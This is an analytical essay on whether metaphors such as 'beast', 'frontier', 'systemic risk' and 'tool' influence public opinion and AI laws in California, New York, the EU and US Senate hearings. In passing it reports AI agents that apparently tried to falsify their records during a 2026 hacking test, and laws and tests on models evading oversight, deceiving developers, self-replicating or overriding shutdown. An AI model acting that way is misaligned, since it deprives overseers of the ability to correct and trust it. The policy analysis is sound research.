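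In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), participants ranked a list of crime policies, since people rarely have to invent a policy from nothing. Across three experiments with 939 people, 42% of those who read crime described as a "beast" ranked an enforcement policy first, compared with 31% of those who read "virus". People who had forgotten the metaphor a few moments later seemed just as affected as those who remembered it. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky added neighbourhood watch programmes to the list and counted them as enforcement, the share choosing enforcement rose by 31 points. That was nearly three times the effect of the metaphor, though part of the increase came from how they classified the new option.

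### Attempts to repeat the result

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, suspected that other phrases in the paragraph were adding to the metaphor's effect. The city was "in good shape" and then "succumbed", which fits crime as either a virus or a beast. The researchers wrote a version without these phrases and another that called crime simply "a problem". In two of their four experiments, they also asked people which policies they preferred before showing them the text.

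None of the four experiments found an effect of the metaphor. In the largest, 1,026 Americans ranked five policies, some for reform and some for enforcement, and the researchers counted the enforcement policies in each person's top two. The average was 1.05 for people who read "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". Simply reading about crime made more difference. In an earlier American experiment, the average rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 afterwards, and the increase did not depend on the word.

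The original researchers replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015). They objected that "problem" was not a neutral substitute, because people thought it made crime sound much less severe than either metaphor did. They also found that people had come to see neighbourhood watch as closer to reform than to enforcement. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people rated it 59 for the earlier study and 37 in 2014. When it was reclassified as reform, a gap of about five points appeared in the data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment, in the direction Thibodeau and Boroditsky had predicted. Their own new experiment produced a similar gap.

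The reclassification was reasonable, since a separate group of people had supplied the new ratings, but it made the result depend heavily on one policy. In the two experiments combined, 32% of people who read "virus" chose neighbourhood watch, compared with 20% of those who read "beast". The policy of expanding welfare and creating jobs, which people rated as the most reform-oriented, was slightly more popular among those who read "beast", although the theory predicts the opposite.

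Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore ran another experiment with only two options, more street patrols or better education. Of the people who read "beast", 61% chose patrols, compared with 53% of those who read "virus". They reported a statistically significant result because 54% of all answers matched the metaphor, more than the 50% expected by chance. A direct comparison of the two groups is less conclusive. With 521 people, the margin of error on the gap is about eight or nine points, so the true difference could be anywhere from roughly zero to 16 points.

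A smaller German study has the same weakness. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 people and reported reproducing the effect. But a quarter of the answers mixed enforcement and reform equally, and the effect was not statistically significant when the researchers counted those answers as the original study had.

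The table compares the main results. For the 2014 study, it uses each person's first choice and the original classification of neighbourhood watch.

| Study | Task | People compared | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011 | Propose a policy, several metaphorical words | 455 | 74% | 56% | +18 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011 | Propose a policy, one metaphorical word | 246 | 71% | 54% | +17 |
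| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011 | Choose a subject to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% | +18 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013 | Choose from four or five policies | 939 | 42% | 31% | +11 |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014 | Rank five policies | 697 | 53% | 55% | −2 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015 | Choose between two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% | +8 |

The metaphor probably has some effect, but a smaller one than the first experiments suggested. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that changing the metaphor made more difference than whether someone was a Republican. By 2015 they estimated the metaphor's effect at 5 to 7 points and party's at 10 to 20. They pointed out that they had changed only one word, whereas politicians can repeat a metaphor and build on it, which might move opinion further.

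### The average effect of a metaphor

*The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) combined earlier experiments, not limited to crime, that compared metaphors with literal language. It found an average correlation of 0.07 between metaphor use and attitude change, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If opinion on a proposal were evenly divided overall, that would mean about 53 or 54 people in 100 supported it after hearing the metaphor, compared with 46 or 47 after hearing the literal version. This seven-point gap is close to what the later crime experiments found.

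Politicians can also convey a metaphor without using its vocabulary. A news report that covers an election only by saying who is ahead in the polls treats it as a race, even if it never uses the word "race". *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) pooled 91 results from 34,783 people and found that metaphorical words and metaphorical ideas both influenced political beliefs and attitudes, but the ideas had a larger effect.

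That finding matters for AI because people can also invoke some AI metaphors without using the usual words. A senator can present AI as a race by comparing American and Chinese chip production, and the House transparency bill describes something like a nutrition label without calling it one. Experiments that change a single word may therefore underestimate a metaphor's political effect. But a report about polls also contains different facts from a report about policies, so comparing the two makes it harder to tell whether the metaphor or the facts changed people's minds.

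### How Americans describe AI

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected metaphors for AI from the public instead of supplying them. The researchers recruited nearly 13,000 Americans online, in 12 monthly groups between May 2023 and August 2024, and asked them to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". They blocked pasting and removed 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's. They then used software to group the rest by meaning and merged the groups by hand into 20 types.

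The most common types of metaphor for AI were a tool and a brain, at about 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9% and an assistant and a robot at 8% each. Only 57 people described AI as a thief, with comments such as "It's basically plagiarism".

Few of the metaphors from congressional hearings were popular with the public. None of the 20 types was a bomb, a food label or a black box, although some of these may be among the more than 1,100 answers that fitted no type. About 2% of people compared AI to an unexplored place such as an ocean or a jungle, which is fairly close to a frontier. The genie was more popular, at 4%, but people who chose it tended to write about its seemingly magical abilities, whereas senators and witnesses had argued about whether anyone could put the genie back in the bottle.

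Over time, people also became more likely to describe AI as a teacher, friend or assistant and less likely to describe it as a computer or search engine. Cheng and colleagues calculated that descriptions of AI as humanlike rose by 34%, while the warmth the descriptions implied rose by 41% and the competence they implied fell by 8%.

A language model did much of the measuring. It counted "AI is a teacher" as humanlike, for example, because "He is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "It is a teacher". But someone who compares AI to a teacher may mean only that it answers questions, so the increase doesn't necessarily show that more people think of AI as a person.

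People who described AI as a god or a brain tended to trust it more and be more willing to use it, while those who called it a thief trusted it less. Age, gender, race, the date and experience with AI tools explained 12% of the variation in trust and 10% of the variation in willingness to use AI. Adding the metaphors, and the warmth, competence and human likeness they implied, raised these figures to 21% and 18%.

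Brigitte Nerlich, on Making Science Public, took this as evidence that metaphors can be used to manipulate trust in AI. The study can't show that, because respondents came up with their own metaphors instead of being assigned them. An illustrator who has lost work to an image generator probably distrusted AI before calling it a thief. Someone with a helpful chatbot may trust it and call it a friend without the word having caused the trust. The changes over time are just as hard to interpret, because the respondents differed each month and AI products were changing too.

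The study also didn't measure views on regulation, and trust is a poor guide to them. Passengers who trust airlines generally still want the government to inspect aircraft, and may trust airlines partly because it does.

### Experiments on words for AI

A direct test would change only the metaphor for AI and then measure support for regulation. An incomplete search for such experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none, though some may well exist. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred AI systems whose metaphors suggested less competence, but a preference between products is weak evidence of whether someone wants a licensing agency. Experiments on whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms are closer to a direct test, but they change which dangers people read about, not just the metaphor.

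Metaphors could affect what people want from government more for AI than for crime. Steen and colleagues suggested that metaphors may matter only when people need them to understand a subject, and that their participants may have understood crime well enough without one. Many people know much less about how a language model works than about burglary. But the effect could also be smaller, because "parrot" doesn't suggest any particular law the way "beast" and "virus" suggest obvious remedies for crime.

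### From survey respondents to legislators

Participants in the crime experiments were mostly students or online workers who read one paragraph and answered within minutes. Legislators hear many metaphors, often from people who disagree. At the May 2023 Senate hearing alone, they heard about nutrition labels, genies, the printing press and the atom bomb. They also have staff who can explain what a bill would do, and party leaders who may already have decided how they should vote.

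These differences probably weaken the effect. In the 2013 experiments, calling crime a "beast" made Democrats and independents 12 or 13 points more likely to choose enforcement, but Republicans were three points less likely to choose it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky thought Republicans might already have firm views on crime. If so, a metaphor should have less influence on legislators whose party has a settled position on AI. In 2023 Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, could still propose a licensing plan together, so metaphors may have had more influence then than they will once the parties have taken sides.

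Hearing competing metaphors doesn't necessarily cancel their effects. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* tested how adults and students responded to rival ways of presenting two issues, urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally, and found that the quality of each presentation mattered a great deal. A metaphor that fits the facts well might therefore remain more persuasive in a legislative hearing than a weak one. Amsalem and Zoizner called framing effects in politics "real, but limited" in the title of their 2020 paper. But such research usually studies ordinary citizens, and its results may not apply to legislators, most of whom know more about politics.

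Even a small effect could matter in a close vote. If legislators responded as people did in the 2015 experiment, changing the metaphor would move one or two votes on a committee of 20. The gap between Republicans and Democrats in that experiment was 22 points, or about four votes on the same committee.

Metaphors might have more influence earlier, when a committee decides what to investigate. In one of the 2011 experiments, people chose a single subject to look into before recommending a policy. Of those who had read "beast", 40% chose policing or prisons, compared with 22% of those who had read "virus". A committee chair makes a similar choice when deciding which experts to invite. A chair who thinks of AI as a consumer product may invite experts on labelling, while one who thinks of it as an insider may invite experts on monitoring, and the two would then hear evidence for different laws.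 But the finding comes from one experiment with 178 people, and the later studies tested policy choices instead.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A good test would give all participants the same account of a real AI incident, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and change only the metaphor in the opening sentence. That sentence might call the system a parrot, a genie, a black box or an insider. A control group would read a plain description. The researchers would check beforehand how alarming each version sounded, because otherwise they might mistake the effect of a frightening word for the effect of a metaphor.

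Participants would choose among specific policies, such as a disclosure label, testing before release, a licence or no new rules. They would also estimate how likely an AI system was to deceive its developers, which would show whether the metaphor had changed their view of alignment risk or only their choice of remedy. To avoid another dispute like the one over neighbourhood watch, a separate group would judge in the same month which policies fitted which metaphor, and the researchers would publish their analysis plan before collecting any answers.

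The experiment would need to be much larger than earlier ones. Detecting a gap of seven points four times out of five takes about 800 people for each wording. Steen and colleagues had about 340 in their largest experiment, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky had about 260 in 2015. Some participants should also read two rival metaphors, as legislators do. The researchers should ask everyone again a few weeks later to see whether any change lasted.

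That would settle the question for the public. To test legislators, the researchers could send different versions of a briefing to members of American state legislatures, who number more than 7,000. Comparing just two wordings would require replies from about 1,600 of them, but legislators are busy and often leave surveys to their staff.

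## Did the metaphors change laws or only label them?

The closest available test is to compare places that regulate much the same models in different terms, since no legislature has passed two versions of an AI law that differ by a single word. California and New York passed laws about "frontier models", while the European Union wrote rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". If the words shaped the rules, the rules should differ in ways one would expect from the words.

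### How "frontier" entered American statutes

By 2024 "frontier" was already common among policy researchers and companies. That year California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, whose short title referred to "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models". An early version, reproduced in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology to review developers' yearly certifications. The safety duties, however, applied to "covered models", which the final version defined as models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called them "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The legislature could have removed "frontier" from the title without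 changing any of those duties.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his objections was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. That is an objection to the scope that "frontier" suggests, but Newsom kept the word when he convened a working group on "AI Frontier Models". Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the group's report. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect the following January, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

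The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the concessions legislators made to opponents. They dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also recast the companies' "safety and security protocols" as "frontier AI frameworks". The word "frontier" appeared more often in the bill as the duties shrank, which suggests that the word did not determine the duties.

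New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The law originally had both cost and compute thresholds, but the final version adopted California's scope, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

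### "Systemic risk" in Europe

The EU took the phrase "systemic risk" from financial regulation, where it means the danger that trouble at one institution will spread and bring down others. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began to identify "systemically important" banks and set stricter requirements for them. They considered a bank's size, how closely other institutions were connected to it, and how hard it would be to replace.

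The AI Act of 2024 applies the phrase "systemic risk" to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. These rules have applied since August 2025.

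The table compares the final version of SB 1047 with the three laws. The California entries follow the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York entries follow the amendments in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU AI Act (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
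| Legal term | Covered model | Frontier model | Frontier model | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk |
| Who must comply | Developers of covered models | Developers of frontier models, with most duties only for large companies | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers that place such a model on the EU market |
| Training compute | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over 10<sup>25</sup> operations creates a presumption |
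| Money threshold | Training cost over $100 million | Annual revenue over $500 million for most duties | Annual revenue over $500 million for most duties | None |
| Harms named | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, including from a model acting with little oversight | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons assistance, unsupervised attacks or crimes, or evasion of control | The same as California | Serious effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale |
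| Duties on loss of control | Be able to shut the model down completely | Publish a plan that covers models circumventing oversight during internal use, and report certain incidents within 15 days | The same plan, with 72 hours to report | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents |

The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, is more specific about the harms. According to Maldonado, it covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Apart from manipulation, this list is close to California's. Legislators using different borrowed words arrived at much the same dangers, probably because they listened to many of the same researchers and companies.

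### A model with 3×10<sup>25</sup> operations

Suppose a company trains a model with 3×10<sup>25</sup> operations and offers it in both the EU and California. That is three times the European threshold but only 30% of California's. In the EU the company must notify the European Commission, then either accept the extra duties or argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. In California the model doesn't count as a frontier model, however dangerous it turns out to be. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require the company to report serious incidents involving it.

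The company might later train the model at length with reinforcement learning. California counts that computation too, so the model would become a frontier model once the additional training exceeded 7×10<sup>25</sup> operations. The company would then have to publish a short transparency report and report critical safety incidents. It would need the full safety framework only if it and its affiliates had earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

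The word "frontier" doesn't explain why California's number is ten times as high. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10<sup>26</sup> for frontier models in July 2023, so officials may have encountered the word and the number together. But President Biden's executive order that October applied the number to "dual-use foundation models". SB 1047 later applied the same number to "covered models", and SB 53 applied it to "frontier models".

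Timing and ambition explain the gap better. The Americans set their threshold above existing models. Maldonado points out that no model on the market had crossed 10<sup>26</sup> when Biden signed the order, and that Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. The EU's negotiators wanted a threshold that at least one existing model already exceeded, and they settled on 10<sup>25</sup> in December 2023, when outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice that.

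The California and EU definitions each fit the other's name better than their own. A frontier is a leading edge, so one might expect a "frontier model" to be one that compares well with its rivals. California instead defines the term by a fixed quantity of computation, regardless of how other models perform. The EU avoids the word "frontier" but defines the capabilities that matter by comparison with the most advanced models.

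### Where the borrowed field left a trace

"Systemic" is more likely to have affected the rules. A bank regulator cares how many others depend on a bank, and the AI Act similarly refers to a model's reach and to harm that can spread along the chain of businesses using it. The Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold, and one of the criteria is how many business customers the model has. A modest model built into thousands of companies' products could therefore come under the EU's strictest rules for models. California's definition doesn't consider the number of users, so it would not cover such a model.

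That is the closest match in these laws between a borrowed word and a legal test, but the word may not have produced the test. In 2022, the EU imposed duties concerning "systemic risks" on very large online platforms, which it identified by their number of users. The drafters of the AI Act may have copied that arrangement along with its name. Even so, the phrase "systemic risk" made user numbers an obvious thing to ask about in a way that "frontier" would not have.

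New York is a useful check on this explanation. Its law puts a new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, although it doesn't use the financial phrase. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and they pay for the office's work. The EU used the phrase but gave the job of regulating to the Commission.

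In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) attribute a much stronger role to analogies. They argue that officials have fallen into an "analogy trap" by treating AI as a product, as infrastructure or as an online platform, and that these comparisons determined the structure of the AI Act. Their best example is the Act's treatment of AI as a product. Makers of high-risk systems must show that a system meets the requirements before selling it, much as makers of lifts and medical devices do. Like Maas, they object that product rules can miss what happens during development.

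The comparison with California gives that objection some support. The EU's duties for general-purpose models fall on providers that place a model on the market, so a model that a company keeps for its own use may not be covered. SB 53 applies to anyone who has started training a frontier model. It requires large developers to plan for the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight, and to send the state regular summaries of the risk from internal use. This is the most important difference between the laws for alignment risk, and it fits the description of the EU law as regulating a product and SB 53 as regulating a developer.

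The EU had a legal reason to treat AI as a product, apart from any metaphor. Its treaties give it broad power to harmonise the rules for goods and services sold across borders, and it has used that power to regulate product safety for decades. California needed no such justification. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues show that the analogies match the rules, but not that European officials would have written different rules if they had thought of AI differently.

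### The same word in Washington

President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gives "frontier" yet another meaning. Officials are to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model" by running classified tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The model trained with 3×10<sup>25</sup> operations could therefore qualify when a much larger model that was worse at hacking might not.

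Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reported that Trump had cancelled an earlier signing because he disliked the text, telling reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. The word "frontier" has therefore been used for compulsory disclosure in California and voluntary testing in Washington, after Anderljung and colleagues had used it to argue for possible licences.

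Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, described the bill's target as "machines humans cannot control". The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the target more broadly than the bill's title suggests. The ban would cover a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people would take "superintelligence" to mean something well beyond human ability, so a legislator who supported the title might be surprised by what the ban includes.

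"Frontier" plays a smaller part in the summary, where it describes the AI systems that a new federal agency would monitor at every stage. The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as overriding a shutdown command. The summary compares the proposed penalty, up to 20 years in prison, with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Because the sponsors themselves link a specific legal mechanism to nuclear law, this is better evidence of influence than a matching date, although they may have wanted a severe penalty first and looked for a precedent afterwards.

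The bill has not become law. Its sponsors cited the July attack on Hugging Face when they announced it, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The attack gave them a reason to act in September regardless of what they called the systems.

### Whether interests choose the words

If metaphors only label laws, something else must explain which label people use, and *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) proposes incentives. Many AI terms have a narrow technical sense and a broader everyday one. Speakers can benefit from the everyday sense and fall back on the technical one when somebody objects, a practice the paper calls "glosslighting". For example, "alignment" suggests to the public that a system shares human values, but a developer may mean only that it scores well on a measure of which answers people prefer.

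LaCroix and colleagues argue that the more exciting word spreads, even among people who use it sincerely, because it brings in more funding, press coverage and sales. They trace the pattern to 1955, when John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" partly to attract money for a summer workshop. Their argument is philosophical, and they didn't test it on legislation.

"Frontier" fits the pattern quite well. Investors may take "frontier developer" to mean that a company leads the field, but under California's SB 53 the company only needs to have used enough computing power. The term is also flattering, whereas few businesses would advertise that they sell a "high-risk system". California took part of its vocabulary from the industry. According to the findings at the start of SB 53, the major developers had already adopted "frontier AI frameworks" voluntarily, and the law makes such frameworks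 compulsory for large companies. The name may have made these duties easier to accept. But the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, still opposed the bill, and although Anthropic supported it, nobody has shown that the name changed Anthropic's position.

A statutory definition also makes it harder to switch between meanings of a word. A company can't change whether SB 53 covers a model by choosing whether to call it "frontier" in an advertisement. Undefined words are more likely to cause disputes. The incidents that developers must report in California include a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. A company might argue that a program without intentions can't deceive anyone. A judge who thought of language models as parrots might find that persuasive, but one who thought of them as insiders probably wouldn't.

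Other words in the same provision could matter just as much. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The July attack took place during a hacking test and is not known to have injured anyone, so it might qualify under SB 53 only because the agents tried to falsify their records. According to the committee's analysis, some incidents were defined more narrowly because of opponents' concerns. Lobbying over such details probably affected what companies must report more than the choice of "frontier" did.

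### From "safety" to "security"

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It was the fourth name in less than two years for a body that began as the Foundation Model Taskforce. Ministers said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They said it would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

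Some of the work changed to match the name, since fraud fits security better than bias does. But the institute had been testing whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks from the start, and its research on loss of control continued. In April 2025 it published a set of tests of whether AI agents could copy themselves without permission. In July it announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which most people would consider a "safety" subject.

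The renaming is also a poor test of a word's influence, because the politics changed at the same time. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (quoted by Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues). Britain wanted good relations with the new US administration, which removed "safety" from the name of its own institute in June. This gave the British government a motive for both the new name and the new priorities, so neither need have caused the other. The alignment research is better evidence because it grew under a name less suited to it, which suggests that staff, budgets and ministers' instructions mattered more than the name.

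### Eighteen state reports

American states often appoint a committee to study a subject before they pass laws on it. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 states had set up such committees on AI and 18 of these had published reports. Some of the reports didn't define AI, and many relied on inconsistent comparisons instead. Illinois's report compared generative AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, Massachusetts's referred to the space race, and others mentioned the internet or the industrial revolution.

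Migineishvili and colleagues suggest that such comparisons could lead to different laws. Lawmakers who compare AI to the internet might write rules on open access and data protection, while those who compare it to a space race might fund research and military projects. The study didn't test whether states that used different metaphors made different recommendations. The recommendations it describes look rather similar, with many states asking for public education, risk assessments, transparency and human oversight. Illinois has since passed a law on frontier models, SB 315, with the same training threshold as California's, according to Maldonado. That threshold, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more likely came from another state's law than from a comparison to electricity or engines, which wouldn't suggest a specific number.

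The 18 reports also omitted alignment risk, in which AI pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. Migineishvili and colleagues compared the reports with a database of 65 documents on AI risk, 48% of which covered this risk. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 57% of the documents but only 16% of the reports. The comparison is a little unfair, since the database's documents were chosen because they classify risks, and a committee on jobs or schools had less reason to mention a rogue system. The reports also date from 2020 to 2025, when there was less evidence of such behaviour.

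Industry was well represented in some of these committees' work. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from companies and only three from civic groups. The reports generally treated AI as unavoidable and gave more space to its benefits than to its risks, as one would expect if interests influence the vocabulary. But a state's early vocabulary doesn't determine its later laws. California's 2023 report was one of the 18 that didn't mention AI pursuing its own goals, but two years later SB 53 named loss of control as a catastrophic risk. The legislature credited the governor's later report on frontier AI and testimony at its hearings. AI safety groups also sponsored the bill.

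### What a word can do in drafting

A bill's title helps determine who pays attention to it. SB 1047 had "frontier" in its title, though its safety duties would have worked without the word. Sanders and Casar use "superintelligence" in the title of their bill to attract people who want a ban, but the bill's definition is broader than the word suggests.

The word "frontier" can also help hold a coalition together, because small companies can take it to mean that a bill is about somebody else. In SB 53, the California legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". People worried about catastrophe and people worried about start-ups could both support a law with that scope, and the state Senate passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none. The revenue threshold probably reassured small companies more than the word did, but the word made the threshold easy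 for anyone to understand.

The most practical effect of the "frontier" metaphor is on which models the law covers by default. According to the findings in SB 53, models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and this may require additional legislation. Regulating those models would therefore require another bill, while the leading companies are already covered. New York then adopted the definition, and later drafters who copy it will start from the same default.

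SB 53 gives the everyday meaning of "frontier" a legal use in one place. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If officials take the phrase literally, they may propose a higher threshold as more models pass the current one. The department can only recommend the change, and the legislature would have to pass it.

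## Which metaphors turned attention toward alignment risk, and which away?

A metaphor can affect which dangers legislators discuss even if it doesn't change the law. Committee hearings are a good place to look for this because time is short and the transcript shows who changed the subject. At the Senate hearing of May 16, 2023, alignment risk came up early, but participants stopped discussing it almost immediately.

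### "A tool, not a creature"

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, reminded Sam Altman of OpenAI that Altman had once called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal immediately suggested a milder reading, that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". He said the effect on jobs was his own biggest nightmare and asked Altman what his was.

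Altman replied about jobs, saying it was important to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", that people had a great deal of control over how they used it, and that it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who spoke next, described her company's training programmes. Gary Marcus then said he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, "and he never told us what his worst fear actually is". Given another chance, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. He didn't name one, and Josh Hawley moved on to elections.

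Altman's description of GPT-4 as a "tool" was fair, since in 2023 it mostly answered prompts. But it didn't address the remark Blumenthal had quoted, which was about future machines more capable than people. The word was only part of the reason the subject changed, because Blumenthal had brought up jobs before Altman spoke.

Altman later raised alignment risk himself. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make if they assumed that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone. Altman proposed testing whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. His answer was about a dangerous model, although Kennedy had mostly been talking about dangerous people. But when Jon Ossoff asked which abilities should make a model subject to licensing, Altman suggested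 persuasion and help with making biological agents, whose dangers are easier to understand as misuse.

Near the end, Marcus said that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman agreed that they had spent most of the time on current risks and thought this appropriate, but he also wanted time for the risks of more capable systems. Hawley then read out his list of harms: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to free elections. He asked, "Did I miss anything?" but moved straight on to the proposed six-month pause, and nobody mentioned loss of control.

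### The comparisons of May 2023

The table lists the main comparisons that senators and witnesses made at the hearing.

| Comparison | Speaker | Remedy the speaker linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | At least seven senators, including Blumenthal, Durbin and Coons | Regulate sooner, and don't repeat the immunity of Section 230 |
| Nutrition label | Blumenthal | Scorecards from independent laboratories |
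| Tool | Montgomery | Rules for risky uses, not for the technology |
| Ladder | Graham | Safety standards and lawsuits |
| Nuclear power plant | Graham and Welch | A licence |
| Printing press or atom bomb | Hawley | None at the time, though he later proposed a right to sue |
| New drug | Marcus | A safety review before wide release |
| CERN | Marcus | International research on AI safety |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Altman | International standards |
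| UN climate panel | Coons | A shared scientific account of the problem |
| Car | Booker | Specialised agencies |
| Railways and Wall Street | Welch | An independent commission |
| Photoshop | Altman | Company policies, regulation and public education |
| Bull in a china shop | Marcus | Access for independent scientists before release |
| Genie | Booker | An agency |
| Counterfeit people | Marcus, borrowing from the philosopher Daniel Dennett | None |
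| Cambrian explosion | Altman | None |

The most common comparison was with social media. At least seven of the 13 senators who spoke brought up Congress's failure to regulate it. They concluded that Congress should act early this time, which helps the case for any kind of AI rule. But the harms they remembered were bullying, child exploitation, false information and lost privacy. Someone who thinks of AI as the next social media will look for a company that profits from harmful content, and has little reason to ask whether the system might resist correction. Altman objected that it was tempting "to use the frame of social media, but this is not social media", because people use ChatGPT alone, to produce content. He didn't mention loss of control there either.

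Speakers who called AI a "tool" disagreed about how to regulate it. Montgomery said AI was "just a tool" and concluded that Congress should regulate particular uses. Lindsey Graham also called it a tool, but he wanted an agency that could license its makers and put them out of business. Mazie Hirono called it a "game-changing tool" and doubted that rules about uses would be enough, because the same system can write a joke or help with election fraud. All three assumed that people decide what AI does.

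Marcus came closer to alignment risk when he compared existing systems to bulls in a china shop, "powerful, reckless, and difficult to control". A bull breaks things without malice and without anyone telling it to. Blumenthal replied that some people might call it "a bomb in a china shop". His version was more frightening but less useful, because a bomb doesn't make mistakes of its own.

Altman used the phrase "Cambrian explosion" at the Senate hearing to describe the many new businesses building products on OpenAI's models. He was responding to Cory Booker's worry that a few companies would control AI. No senator took up the phrase. In the same exchange, Altman said that few companies would be able to train "the true frontier models" and that they needed "incredible scrutiny". He seems to have used "frontier" to mean only the most advanced models. The paper that made danger part of the term's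 definition came out seven weeks later.

### Six hearings and three shared beliefs

The May hearing was the first of six that Blumenthal's subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Leach studied about 15 hours of testimony from all six. Leach classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of testimony by theme to look for beliefs that industry witnesses expressed and senators repeated.

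Leach found three such beliefs, the first being that AI would bring tremendous benefits. Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer, but added that its systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second, Blumenthal included curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Academics made large promises too. Stuart Russell estimated that artificial general intelligence would be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

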